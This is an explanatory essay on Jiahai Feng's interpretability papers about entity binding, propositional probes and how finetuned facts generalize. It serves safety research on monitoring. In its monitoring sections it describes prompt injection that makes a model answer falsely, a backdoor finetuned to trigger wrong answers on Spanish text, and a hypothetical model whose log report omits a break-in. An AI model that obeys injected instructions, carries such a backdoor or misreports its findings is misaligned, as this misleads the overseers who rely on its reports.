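# Jiahai Feng's aims for interpretability and for understanding how language models generalize

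## Who Jiahai Feng is and what the papers say they are for

Jiahai Feng is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Feng studies language models, which are networks that take in text and compute which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next.

Three papers are the core of the work. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023; "the binding paper") studies how a model keeps track of which person or object in a text has which attribute. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024; "the probes paper") uses that result to build a method for reading simple statements off a model's internal numbers. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining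 Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025; "the finetuning paper") examines how a model that learns a new fact in training becomes able to answer questions about what follows from it. Feng is first author of all three. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote all of them, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, co-wrote the later two. Both are also at Berkeley.

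The earliest paper in dblp's *Jiahai Feng*, an entry in the main computer science bibliography, is *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020), written with Max Tegmark and others on symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of data. The entry also lists two papers with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and others, a 2022 paper that tested language models on reasoning problems unlike those in their training data and a 2023 paper that used language to help a system learn to plan. The binding paper came out in October 2023 and the planning paper that December, and both appeared at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in 2024. The probes paper appeared at ICLR in 2025, and the finetuning paper appeared that year at ICML, another large machine learning conference. A second list, ML Anthology's *Feng, Jiahai*, adds a NeurIPS 2025 paper with Arjun Patrawala as first author, on how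 neighbouring layers of a model partly undo each other's effects. Feng has co-authors on every item in both lists, so nearly every statement of purpose quoted below is a joint one.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's long-run future, including AI, first funded Feng's part of the research. Both later papers acknowledge the OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship, part of a grant programme for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Steinhardt had support from the National Science Foundation and from Open Philanthropy, which also funded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Funders who worry about advanced AI therefore paid for a good part of this research, which is evidence of how they saw the work and weaker evidence of why Feng does it.

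### One fact in two places

Take two short sentences: "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." They are the opening example of the probes paper. Suppose someone types them into a model and then asks where Alice lives. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a contribution from the vectors at that position and the earlier ones, and adds it to the running total. If x<sub>i</sub> is the vector that enters layer i and c<sub>i</sub> is the layer's contribution, the next layer receives

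x<sub>i+1</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>i</sub>.

These running vectors are the **activations**, and they change with the text. In Tulu-2-13b, the model Feng and colleagues used for the probes, each token has a vector of 5,120 numbers at each of 40 layers, or about 205,000 numbers for the word "Laos" alone.

The arithmetic that leads from one vector to the next uses a different set of numbers, the **weights**. Tulu-2-13b has about 13 billion of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text.

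If we swap the countries, so that Alice lives in Peru and Bob in Laos, the right answer changes even though the model's weights and the words in the text are the same. Whatever ties Alice to Laos in the original text must therefore be in the activations. Feng and Steinhardt make this argument in a single sentence, and it leads them to look for the tie (the "binding") in the activations rather than the weights.

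The same sentence can also reach a model through **finetuning**, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. If "Alice lives in Laos" is one of those texts, the training procedure computes how probable the model made "Laos" after "Alice lives in" and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. After enough of these adjustments, a user can ask where Alice lives in a new session and get "Laos", even though the prompt contains only the question. The fact must be in the adjusted weights, because nothing else carries over from training to the session.

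Most research on factual knowledge in language models had dealt with facts of this second sort, typically ones learned in pretraining, the first phase of training on a huge amount of text. Feng and Steinhardt contrasted this with their own subject, relations that a model picks up from context and recalls from activations. The probes paper also studies relations of this kind, while the finetuning paper moves to facts of the second sort.

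Having a fact in its weights is not enough for a model to answer questions that depend on it. If a user asks what language people speak in Alice's country, the model has to bring Laos from its weights into its activations, then take one more step to reach "Lao". The finetuning paper's example is a John Doe who lives in Tokyo, and the answer is Japanese. This is called out-of-context reasoning because the fact that the answer depends on doesn't appear in the prompt. Feng and colleagues describe it as a communication problem in which finetuning is the sender, the change in the weights is the channel, and the model's computation at question time is the receiver. They are puzzled by how the sender and receiver come to share a code that nobody designed.

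A tool that reads activations can find only what the model computes for the text at hand. If finetuning has put a fact in the weights but the current prompt does not call it up, the activations may contain no trace of it. According to a footnote in the finetuning paper, the weight changes are often low-rank, meaning that they alter a component's output only for inputs that lie in certain directions. Reading what a model represents now and knowing what its training has taught it are therefore separate problems, and solving one would not automatically solve the other.

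This work also makes repeated use of **probes**, simple classifiers that read a piece of information from a model's activations. A probe for countries might hold one direction in activation space for each country. It takes the dot product of a token's activation with each direction and outputs the country with the highest score, or no country if every score falls below a threshold. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but accuracy alone does not show that the model uses the information, because the probe may be detecting something that is merely correlated with it.

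A **causal intervention** addresses that worry by changing an internal value and observing how the answers change. Feng and Steinhardt lay out the procedure step by step, and with Alice it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." and save the activations.
2. Run it on a second text with other names and countries, say "Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan."
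3. Replace the saved activations at "Laos" with those at "Italy", and hold all the others fixed.
4. Ask the model where Alice lives, and where Bob lives.

If the answer for Alice is still Laos, the replaced activations play no part in answering. If the model now answers every question as though it had been given only the second text, those few activations held all the information it uses to answer. Both extremes are unlikely, as the authors remark, and the interesting results lie between them, such as when the answer for Alice changes to Italy but the answer for Bob is still Peru. For brevity, they write that a model "believes" a text when its answers agree with it, and they clarify in a footnote that they don't mean belief in the human sense. The finetuning paper applies the same idea to weights. One can give a single component its finetuned weights, leave the rest of the model unchanged,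 and check whether the right answer becomes more probable.

### The stated aims, in order

The motive in the binding paper is mostly scientific. Feng and Steinhardt write that language models do well on reasoning benchmarks, that the mechanisms are largely unknown, and that society is already using the models. They say this has led to calls to understand the models better, "so as to know why they work and when they fail". The link to safety is their citation for these calls, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper that Steinhardt co-wrote. In the conclusion they place their work within a larger effort to interpret reasoning "by decomposing it into primitive skills", with binding as one such skill. They also hope that what researchers learn from one large model will carry over to others, but they label this as speculation.

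The probes paper starts from cases where a model contradicts the text in front of it, which may happen because irrelevant examples misled it, training left it with a bias, or someone tampered with its prompt or training data. Feng and colleagues call such answers unfaithful, and they want to interpret the model's internal states in order to "monitor and correct" them. This works only if the model represents the text correctly and the fault arises between that representation and the output. A model that answers "Peru" for Alice may then still represent Laos in its activations, where a probe can find it. Feng and colleagues state this as a hypothesis and connect it to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, on finding out what a model knows when its answers may not reveal it.

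They call monitoring "particularly pertinent" now that developers deploy language models as autonomous agents. They do not explain why, but the reason is presumably that an agent acts on its conclusions, often before anyone has read them. They are more guarded in the paper's conclusion than in its opening, writing that probes can serve as monitors once they are "scaled to sufficient complexity to be useful" and so conceding that the ones they built were not.

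In the first paragraph of the finetuning paper, Feng and colleagues ask a different question, "What and how do LMs learn from each sentence?" They write that a detailed answer could explain both the capabilities and the failures that result from training, and could help people build "safe and robust" systems. In the discussion they go further and hope for "an underlying theory of generalization", which would explain how a model gets from the examples it saw to cases it did not see. They want this theory to treat training as a process in which what a model learns from a sentence depends on what it has already learned.

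*How do language models generalize to implications of facts they are trained on?*, an undated draft by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt on Feng's website, contains an earlier and bolder wording of the same aim. Some of its section references are still broken. They observe that new capabilities often surprise the people who train models, and suggest that a deeper theory "could perhaps predict the existence or the impossibility of certain capabilities". They cite two warnings when discussing the use of such a theory for safety, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues and *Risks from Learned Optimization* by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. At the end of the draft, they suggest that a full classification of the mechanisms behind out-of-context reasoning could give "strong bounds" on what kinds of generalization are possible, which they call an ambitious result.

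The ICML version drops the two citations, the bounds, and the discussion of impossibility. It covers four models instead of one, and mentions safe and robust systems at the beginning and end. It doesn't explain these changes, but its results point to a possible reason. They include a small amount of generalization that the proposed mechanism does not account for, and the paper suggests that some additional, unknown mechanism is at work. A list of mechanisms that may be incomplete can't be used to establish what is impossible, so a promise of strong bounds would have been hard to keep.

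The impact statement, a short statement ICML asks authors to write on the consequences of their work, is identical in both versions. According to the statement, a better understanding of deep learning "may potentially lead to stronger theories", which in turn "could help society develop and deploy deep learning systems more safely". This link to safety is indirect, and both steps are hedged. The link is much more direct in the probes paper, where the method itself is meant to become the safeguard.

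Judging by the dates of the papers, Feng was pursuing both aims at once rather than replacing one with the other. The probes paper first came out in June 2024, but the revised version, which contains the remark about agents, is from December 2024, the same month the finetuning paper first appeared. The method is also much the same throughout. All three papers use small artificial worlds of names, places and the like, propose a simple internal structure, and test it by intervening on the model.

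The stated purpose of the fourth Berkeley paper, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, fits the same pattern. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) credit interpretability with new techniques for "building, monitoring, and controlling language models", and cite the probes paper as one example. But they also found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to cancel part of what the layer just before it wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. Some of what a tool reads at a single layer may therefore be gone one layer later. Propositional probes read from single layers, the 20th for names and countries and the 15th for binding, so the finding is a reason to check them. It doesn't show that they are affected,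 since the seven families include Llama 3 but not Llama 2, on which Tulu-2-13b is built.

One text carries Feng's name alone, the abstract of an invited talk at the 2025 conference of the Cognitive Science Society. It appears in *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*, the programme of a symposium by Leshinskaya, Webb and colleagues. Feng presents the binding and probes results together and concludes that language models often use "simple and robust representations". The organisers connected the talk to the old dispute over whether networks of simple units can do what seems to require explicit symbols. The abstract does not mention safety or monitoring, but the audience of cognitive scientists could explain that, so the omission reveals little about Feng's priorities. It does mean that Feng has made the case for this research as a contribution to safety jointly with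 Russell and Steinhardt.

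## The aim of explaining reasoning by its basic skills

If a model is told that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, it needs two skills to name the city Bob lives in. It must connect Bob with Thailand rather than France, which is called binding, and it must recall that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt call skills of this size primitive. If researchers can work out how a model performs each one, they can hope to explain longer reasoning as a combination of them. Binding is a natural place to begin, because a model needs it whenever a text mentions two or more things of the same kind. Feng and Steinhardt leave the search for other primitive skills to future work.

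They also say their results suggest that larger models may be easier to interpret than small ones, contrary to the common intuition that size brings complexity. They speculate that findings will carry over from one large model to others, because unrelated model families may be converging on the same internal representations.

### The binding ID mechanism

They hypothesize that a model in effect numbers the pairs as it reads, so that Alice and France share one internal marker and Bob and Thailand share another. This marker, or **binding ID**, depends on the order of the pairs, whatever the names and countries are. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose ID matches Bob's.

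In the activations, the ID takes the form of a vector added to the vector for the content:

- Alice: f<sub>E</sub>(Alice) + b<sub>E</sub>(0)
- France: f<sub>A</sub>(France) + b<sub>A</sub>(0)
- Bob: f<sub>E</sub>(Bob) + b<sub>E</sub>(1)
- Thailand: f<sub>A</sub>(Thailand) + b<sub>A</sub>(1)

Here f is the content vector, b is the binding vector, and the subscripts E and A stand for entity (the person) and attribute (the country). The vectors b<sub>E</sub>(0) and b<sub>A</sub>(0) need not be equal, as long as the model treats them as a match.

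Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30b, a Meta model with about 30 billion weights. One prediction is **factorizability**, meaning that each activation holds its own piece of the text and an experimenter can exchange it separately. They tested this with the intervention described earlier, replacing the activations at "France" with those at "Italy". If Italy also came first in its own text, the ID stays the same, so the model should now place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok, and it did. When they replaced both the name and the country of a pair, the model answered correctly about the new person, but it spread its probability about evenly over the options when asked about the old one.

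Another prediction is **position independence**, meaning that if the model matches by ID, the tokens' positions in the text should not matter. The models in this study compute position inside the attention step, in which a token draws information from earlier tokens, so an experimenter can change an activation's apparent position without altering the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the apparent positions of the two names, and the answers hardly changed. When they did the same with the countries, a country gradually became somewhat more probable as it moved later in the text, whichever person the question was about. They treat this as a bias unrelated to binding and correct for it when they compute accuracy.

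The most direct test is to swap the binding vectors themselves. Nobody can read b<sub>A</sub>(1) off an activation, since it comes mixed with content, but it is possible to estimate a difference. Using 500 samples, the authors subtracted activations at the first country from activations at the second and averaged the results. The content averages out, which leaves

Δ<sub>A</sub> = b<sub>A</sub>(1) − b<sub>A</sub>(0).

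Adding Δ<sub>A</sub> to the activation at "France" and subtracting it from the one at "Thailand" should swap the two IDs, so the model answers that Alice is in Bangkok. Swapping the IDs of the names should have the same effect, and doing both swaps should cancel out. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text.

| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
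|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

After the swap, accuracy fell to almost zero, so the model was giving the other person's city nearly every time. If the swap had merely damaged the binding information, accuracy should have fallen to about 0.5, the score for guessing between the two cities. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above.

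Feng and Steinhardt also made new IDs by adding or scaling binding vectors. These work as long as the two in use are far enough apart for the model not to confuse them. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the IDs occupy a continuous **binding subspace**, which the probes paper later located by a different method, based on second derivatives.

An appendix comes closest to testing the larger aim, that explaining one skill helps explain reasoning built on it. The text says that Elizabeth lives in the capital city of France. The question says that the person living in Paris likes tan and the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, then asks what colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65b scored 0.73 and 0.79 on the two people. With the IDs swapped on one side, it scored between 0.24 and 0.28, roughly what it would score if all its answers were reversed. With both sides swapped, it returned to 0.71 and 0.77.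 Changing the binding therefore changed answers that depended on it through two further steps of inference.

### Other tasks, and an exception

If binding is a general skill, the same vectors should work in different kinds of text. In a version of the capitals task with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the binding vectors with ones they had computed on other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own vectors, 0.87 with vectors from a task that lists all the names before all the countries, 0.80 with vectors from a task about favourite foods, and 0.71 with vectors from a task about coloured shapes. Guessing would give 0.33.

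Vectors from a fifth task, BIOS, reached only 0.47. Its attributes are short biographies from which the model has to infer an occupation. The method was not expected to work fully here, since it alters a single token and a biography runs to a whole sentence. That is a reasonable explanation, but much ordinary text also describes attributes in whole sentences rather than in a single word like "France".

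In the paper that introduced binding IDs, they also found a task on which a model binds in a different way. The prompt first assigns letters to options, for instance "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and then shows a film review to classify. LLaMA-30b could not do the task, so they used Tulu-13b, which was further trained to follow instructions. They took a second prompt with the letters exchanged and copied over only the activations at the end of each option (for "Negative", the fragment "ative" and the space after it). These tokens and the order of the options are the same in both prompts, so if the model used binding IDs, the copy should change nothing. Instead, it almost completely switched the model's answers to the other set of letters. The model had stored the letter together with the option, a second binding mechanism that they call **direct binding**.

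### Longer lists and crowded sentences

All these tests used two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested up to 20 pairs and found that the mechanism that works for short lists becomes unreliable in the middle of long ones.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the mechanism for short lists "positional" because it uses a pair's rank in the list, such as second of four. This is compatible with the position independence that Feng and Steinhardt found, which concerns where tokens are in the text. When they moved tokens after the model had given them binding IDs, the IDs moved with them. Binding IDs follow the pair's rank, since the first pair gets ID 0 and the second gets ID 1. A model can therefore retrieve by rank and ignore token position, which is a fair summary of both papers for short lists.

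To separate rank from other cues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts in which each possible mechanism leads to a different answer. The first text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They took the activation at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and inserted it at the same place in the first. If the activation holds a rank ("the second pair"), the model will answer jam. If it holds the name Ann (what they call the **lexical** mechanism), the model will answer ale. If it holds a pointer to the word "pie" itself (the **reflexive** mechanism), the model will answer pie.

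With 20 pairs, rank determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others went to pairs close to the right rank, as if the model represented rank only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for much of the difference. Padding shorter lists with filler to the length of the longest produced much the same pattern, so the number of pairs matters more than the amount of text. The weaker effect of rank in the middle helps explain why Feng and Steinhardt got such clean results with lists of two pairs, which have no middle positions.

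The skill is thus more complicated than a single system of IDs, but still simple enough to write as a formula. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the answers as a blurred peak at the right rank plus two sharp peaks for the other mechanisms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their formula agreed with the output of a small Gemma model at 0.95 on average. A formula using rank alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming that every answer was equally likely.

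Another complication is that one token can hold information about two people. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-32B while it read descriptions of eight characters. On the tokens describing Bob, the probes could read both Bob's trait and that of Alice, who came just before him. The model stored the two in largely separate directions, a "current-entity slot" and a "prior-entity slot". It used the prior-entity slot to answer who came after Alice and to detect that two neighbours had opposite traits. But altering that slot did not change the model's answer when asked whether anyone in the list was tall, even though a probe could read the information there. Feng and Steinhardt had claimed that only the content and ID in these activations matter for answering a query. This holds for direct questions about one person, but questions about how two people relate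 also use the prior-entity slot.

Bogdan and Lindsey then tried sentences that put two bindings on one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on who does what, and much larger open models often made mistakes, although most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, recent frontier models at the time, mostly succeeded. Bogdan and Lindsey list several ways these two models might do it but could not inspect their internals to check.

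### Size and convergence

Feng and Steinhardt found that ID swaps worked better in larger models, both in the LLaMA family and in Pythia, a series of open research models. Only the larger models had binding IDs at all. Part of this trend may be because very small models can hardly do the task, so they have no binding mechanism to find. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave the smallest Pythia model a single pair to remember, and it answered correctly 7% of the time, against 4% for guessing.

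Ravulapalli and Chadha, of the company Efficient Computation, also measured how many pairs a model can be given before its recall drops more than halfway to chance. For Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion weights, the numbers were 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4. For Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion, they were 3, 10, 24 and 16. So Pythia's binding IDs became cleaner with size while its capacity stayed about the same. This doesn't contradict Feng and Steinhardt, who made no claim about capacity, but a mechanism can evidently become more orderly without handling more pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that retrieval by rank grew stronger with size in the Qwen family, which offers some support for the claim about size. That claim is hardest to test on the frontier models that can parse the sentence about Alice, Bob and the food, because nobody outside the companies that make them can check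 whether their binding is still easy to interpret.

The evidence so far supports the speculation about convergence fairly well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of three mechanisms in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. Feng and Steinhardt suggested that models might converge because of properties of natural language together with the models' built-in tendencies.

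Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training small models from scratch, mainly to continue patterns such as ABA or ABB with arbitrary tokens. They then swapped the internal vectors for the roles A and B and counted how often the answer flipped, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done with IDs. At the point where the models had learned the task, at most 5% of answers flipped with a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens, and nearly all flipped with 500 or more. Removing features of the architecture that seemed important for such reasoning made little difference. On a separate binding task, the variety of the training data also affected whether binding IDs emerged, while the architecture did not. These results support the part of the explanation about data and count against the part about architecture.

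These toy models only partly resembled large ones, however. They worked out the pattern with the kind of component that earlier research had found in large language models, but then applied it to new tokens in a different way. Results also vary between large models. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi. Models that show this effect learn it during pretraining, and the researchers suggest that a detail of the architecture may be responsible. A study of Phi alone would have missed the effect, so researchers still have to check each result on each model family.

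### Predicting when a model will fail

Feng and Steinhardt wanted to know when models fail as well as why they work. Research on binding suggests some answers. If a model represents rank less precisely in the middle of a list, it should make more errors there and tend to confuse neighbouring pairs. Bogdan and Lindsey's crowded sentences are a weaker example, because the two researchers had expected models to handle them and explained the failure only afterwards.

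Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) properly tested the question, though not on binding, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used tasks for which researchers already knew at least part of the mechanism, and located the activations that carry the key intermediate result. To predict whether the model had answered a new question correctly, they copied these activations from the new question into several old questions that the model had answered correctly. If the model then gave the answers that the copied result implies, they predicted that it had got the new question right.

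The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The hard part was predicting errors after the input changed, for example through typos or a switch to another language. On these predictions, the method did best in eight of ten tests and beat earlier approaches by 13.84% on average. In one task, the model must work out which of two people receives something. When the researchers changed the language of the names, the method's AUC was 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence.

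The advantage depends on how well researchers understand the mechanism. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they understand little beyond how a model handles the format. The method scored 0.785 on unaltered MMLU questions, against 0.810 for plain confidence. Open-ended reasoning is surely closer to MMLU than to the task with two names. The method evaluates one answer at a time, after the model has processed the question, so it doesn't list in advance the situations where a model will go wrong.

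The nearest equivalent for binding itself is *Legible Failures* by Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026). They gave 16 models eight pairs to remember, followed by a stretch of random tokens and a question. When a model answered wrongly, a probe on its activations still found the right answer about 32% of the time, against 12.5% for a random pick from the eight. In some of these failures the model had the correct binding and did not use it, though in most of them the probe could not find the correct binding either. A score based on whether probe and model disagreed detected errors better than the model's confidence did, by 0.079 in AUC, but was not clearly better than a simple measure of how widely the model spread its probability.

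## The aim of monitoring a model by reading what it represents

The probes paper bases its case for monitoring on the hypothesis that a model often interprets a text correctly but still answers questions about it incorrectly. Feng and colleagues use the term "latent world state" for what the model internally represents as true according to the text. If a hostile instruction or a bias from training changes the answer but not this state, a monitor should read both.

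If they are right, an overseer can check a model's report without relying on the model's honesty. Suppose a model goes through thousands of pages of server logs that nobody has time to read, and reports that nothing unusual happened. If the model's activations represent a break-in that the report leaves out, the overseer has reason to doubt the report, even without reading the logs.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) explored reading such states before the probes paper. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, they probed two earlier language models, BART and T5, on texts about beakers of coloured liquid and on a text-based game. They encoded each candidate statement as a sentence and had a classifier choose the one that best fitted the activations. Feng and colleagues instead assemble statements from parts. Their artificial world has 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and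 14 occupations. There are 4,260 possible statements linking a name to a country, food or occupation, but a probe only has to recognise 131 items.

### From words to statements

A **propositional probe** works in three steps:

1. Four domain probes, for names, countries, foods and occupations, go over every token and report which item it stands for, if any.
2. For each country, food or occupation found, a binding similarity score measures how strongly it is tied to each name in the text. The name with the highest score wins.
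3. The kind of item supplies the relation. A country paired with Alice gives LivesIn(Alice, Peru), a food gives LikesToEat, and an occupation gives WorksAs.

The domain probes are simple differences of averages. The direction for Peru, for example, is the average activation at "Peru" in the training texts minus the mean of these averages across all the countries. To choose which activations to read, the researchers compared pairs of texts with different answers. They estimated how much each activation contributed to the difference by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of the answer. Most of the contribution came from the middle layers, at the word itself (at its last token, if it has two).

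Pairing names with attributes was harder, because the earlier binding experiments had estimated only the difference between two binding IDs. That is enough to swap the IDs but not to tell whether two given tokens share one. Feng and colleagues therefore assumed that there is a matrix H for which b<sub>E</sub>(k)<sup>T</sup> H b<sub>A</sub>(k′) is large only when k = k′, meaning that the name and the attribute belong together. They wanted H to capture structure in the model rather than in the dataset, so they measured how the model responds to changes in its activations. An H fitted to labelled examples would capture only the IDs that occur in those examples.

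Take "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." The first step is to erase the binding, by moving the binding vectors of the two names to the midpoint between them and doing the same for the countries. The model can then only guess who lives where. Next come two small pushes, x for the names and y for the countries, with opposite signs for the two people. Together the changes are:

- Alice: add ½Δ<sub>E</sub> + x
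- Bob: subtract ½Δ<sub>E</sub> + x
- Laos: add ½Δ<sub>A</sub> + y
- Peru: subtract ½Δ<sub>A</sub> + y

The binding strength F(x, y) is the probability the model gives to the right country, averaged over a question about Alice and one about Bob. Without any push, F(0, 0) = 0.5. Pushing only the names should not help, since the countries still look alike to the model, and the same goes for pushing only the countries. F should rise only when x and y match. The simplest function that behaves like this is F(x, y) ≈ ½ + x<sup>T</sup>Hy, and differentiating it once by x and once by y leaves

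H = ∇<sub>x</sub>∇<sub>y</sub>F(x, y),

up to a scaling factor. A matrix of second derivatives is a Hessian, which gives the method its name. Here it has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, and the researchers computed it from 20 short texts in about five hours.

Most of those directions have little to do with binding. A standard decomposition, H = USV<sup>T</sup>, sorts them by strength, and the top 50 make up the binding subspace. The similarity score for two tokens s and t is then

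d(Z<sub>s</sub>, Z<sub>t</sub>) = Z<sub>s</sub><sup>T</sup> U S<sup>2</sup> U<sup>T</sup> Z<sub>t</sub>,

where Z is a token's activation at layer 15 and U and S keep only the top 50 directions. In words, it is a dot product inside the subspace that gives the stronger directions more weight.

To check that the model uses this subspace, Feng and colleagues swapped the parts of two names' activations that lie in it. H came from texts about two people, but they tested the swaps on texts about three, and the model's answers swapped for every pair. A subspace found by gradient descent worked for swapping the first and second person but not the second and third. The score d, however, did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third, perhaps because some of the 50 directions carry something other than binding. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be too noisy for more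 than two people.

### How well the probes read

The tests used Tulu-2-13b and texts that give the country, favourite food and occupation of two people. The researchers trained the probes on texts made from a fixed template. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo then rewrote the texts as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. These harder texts were not entirely new to the method, because the researchers had set the probes' thresholds using a separate batch of stories and translations. For comparison, they also asked Tulu-2-13b questions about each text, restricting its answers to items from the right domain.

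Their main measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of true statements a method returns divided by the number of statements that are either returned or true. If six statements are true and a method returns five of them plus one false one, it scores 5/7, or about 0.71. The table also gives the share of texts on which a method got everything right.

| Text | Model's answers, Jaccard | Probes, Jaccard | Model's answers, all right | Probes, all right |
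|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Templates, prompt injection | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Stories, prompt injection | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Spanish, prompt injection | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Spanish, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The paper reports that on ordinary texts the probes come within 10% of the model's own answers by the Jaccard index. The gap is larger under a stricter measure that requires every fact to be right. On stories, the probes met this standard in 55% of cases and the model's answers in 93%. Someone who raised an alarm whenever the two disagreed would therefore mostly be catching the probes' mistakes. The binding subspace does matter, though, since replacing it with a random subspace lowered the score on templates from 0.99 to 0.33.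 A method that finds all the items but pairs half of them wrongly would also score 0.33.

The lower rows of the table test the hypothesis itself. In the prompt injection test, an instruction placed before the text told the model to answer falsely. The model's answers got much worse, but the probes' readings hardly changed. Because the instruction came first, it could have distorted the model's representation of the text, and evidently it didn't. An instruction placed after the text could not have affected those readings, since an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones.

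For the backdoor test, the researchers finetuned the model to answer wrongly when triggered by Spanish text. The model's answers scored zero, while the probes scored 0.68. But the probes had scored 0.78 before, so the finetuning either slightly damaged the representation or moved it away from the directions the probes use.

The gender bias test is a partial exception to the hypothesis. The texts gave the occupations and genders of two people, sometimes against stereotype, and the probe compared how strongly an occupation was bound to "male" and to "female". Both the model's answers and the probe did worse when the text went against stereotype, but the drop was much smaller for the probe. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects both how the model binds occupations to genders and how it answers. A monitor that reads the binding can therefore correct only for the bias in answering.

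### What a faithful reading leaves out

Word order also affects the representation. Feng and colleagues tried texts that introduce Alice and Bob together, then give the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probes got both people right in 44% of these texts. Pairing at random would give 25%, and pairing by order of mention would give 0%, so the subspace seems to carry a mixture of order and meaning. When the researchers required the two people to have different countries, accuracy rose to 76%. The model itself tended to name Alice as both people in a related sentence, "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France." The representation is probably muddled in such cases, and if so, even a perfect probe would give a muddled reading.

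Texts that describe changes pose a further difficulty. If a story moves a ball from one box to another, the model's latent world state should change too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that models tend to gather the relevant information and work out a box's contents when a question requires it, rather than keep a full record as they read. A probe on the story's tokens may therefore find no up-to-date state. Feng and colleagues had named modeling state changes as a topic for later research. Even for static texts, the hypothesis applies to only some errors. When Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari tested lists of eight pairs, a probe could recover the right answer in only about a third of the cases where the model had answered wrongly.

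Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), had already questioned whether probes read beliefs at all. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, they examined two kinds of probe meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. The probes failed in basic ways, for example on negated versions of the statements. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that such a probe can pick up any feature that correlates with truth in its training examples. This criticism applies less to propositional probes, because they read what a text says, which the researchers know, and because swapping activations in the binding subspace changes the answers. The evidence for the domain probes is weaker because it comes from a gradient estimate instead of an actual intervention.

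The method works only in a closed world. It recognises items from fixed lists and infers the relation from the kind of item, so it cannot distinguish the country where Alice lives from the country where she was born. Newer work gives some reason to think that the model itself represents this difference. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied longer texts in which each person or object has several attributes, such as the city someone comes from and the city they live in now. They found a binding subspace laid out like a grid, in which one direction encodes which entity an attribute belongs to and another encodes which relation connects them. Two to five dimensions were enough to read both. Pushing activations along this subspace lowered the model's accuracy, while pushing them along random directions had little or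 no effect. However, a relation's position in the grid reflects its order of appearance in the text, so a monitor would still have to find out which relation each position stands for.

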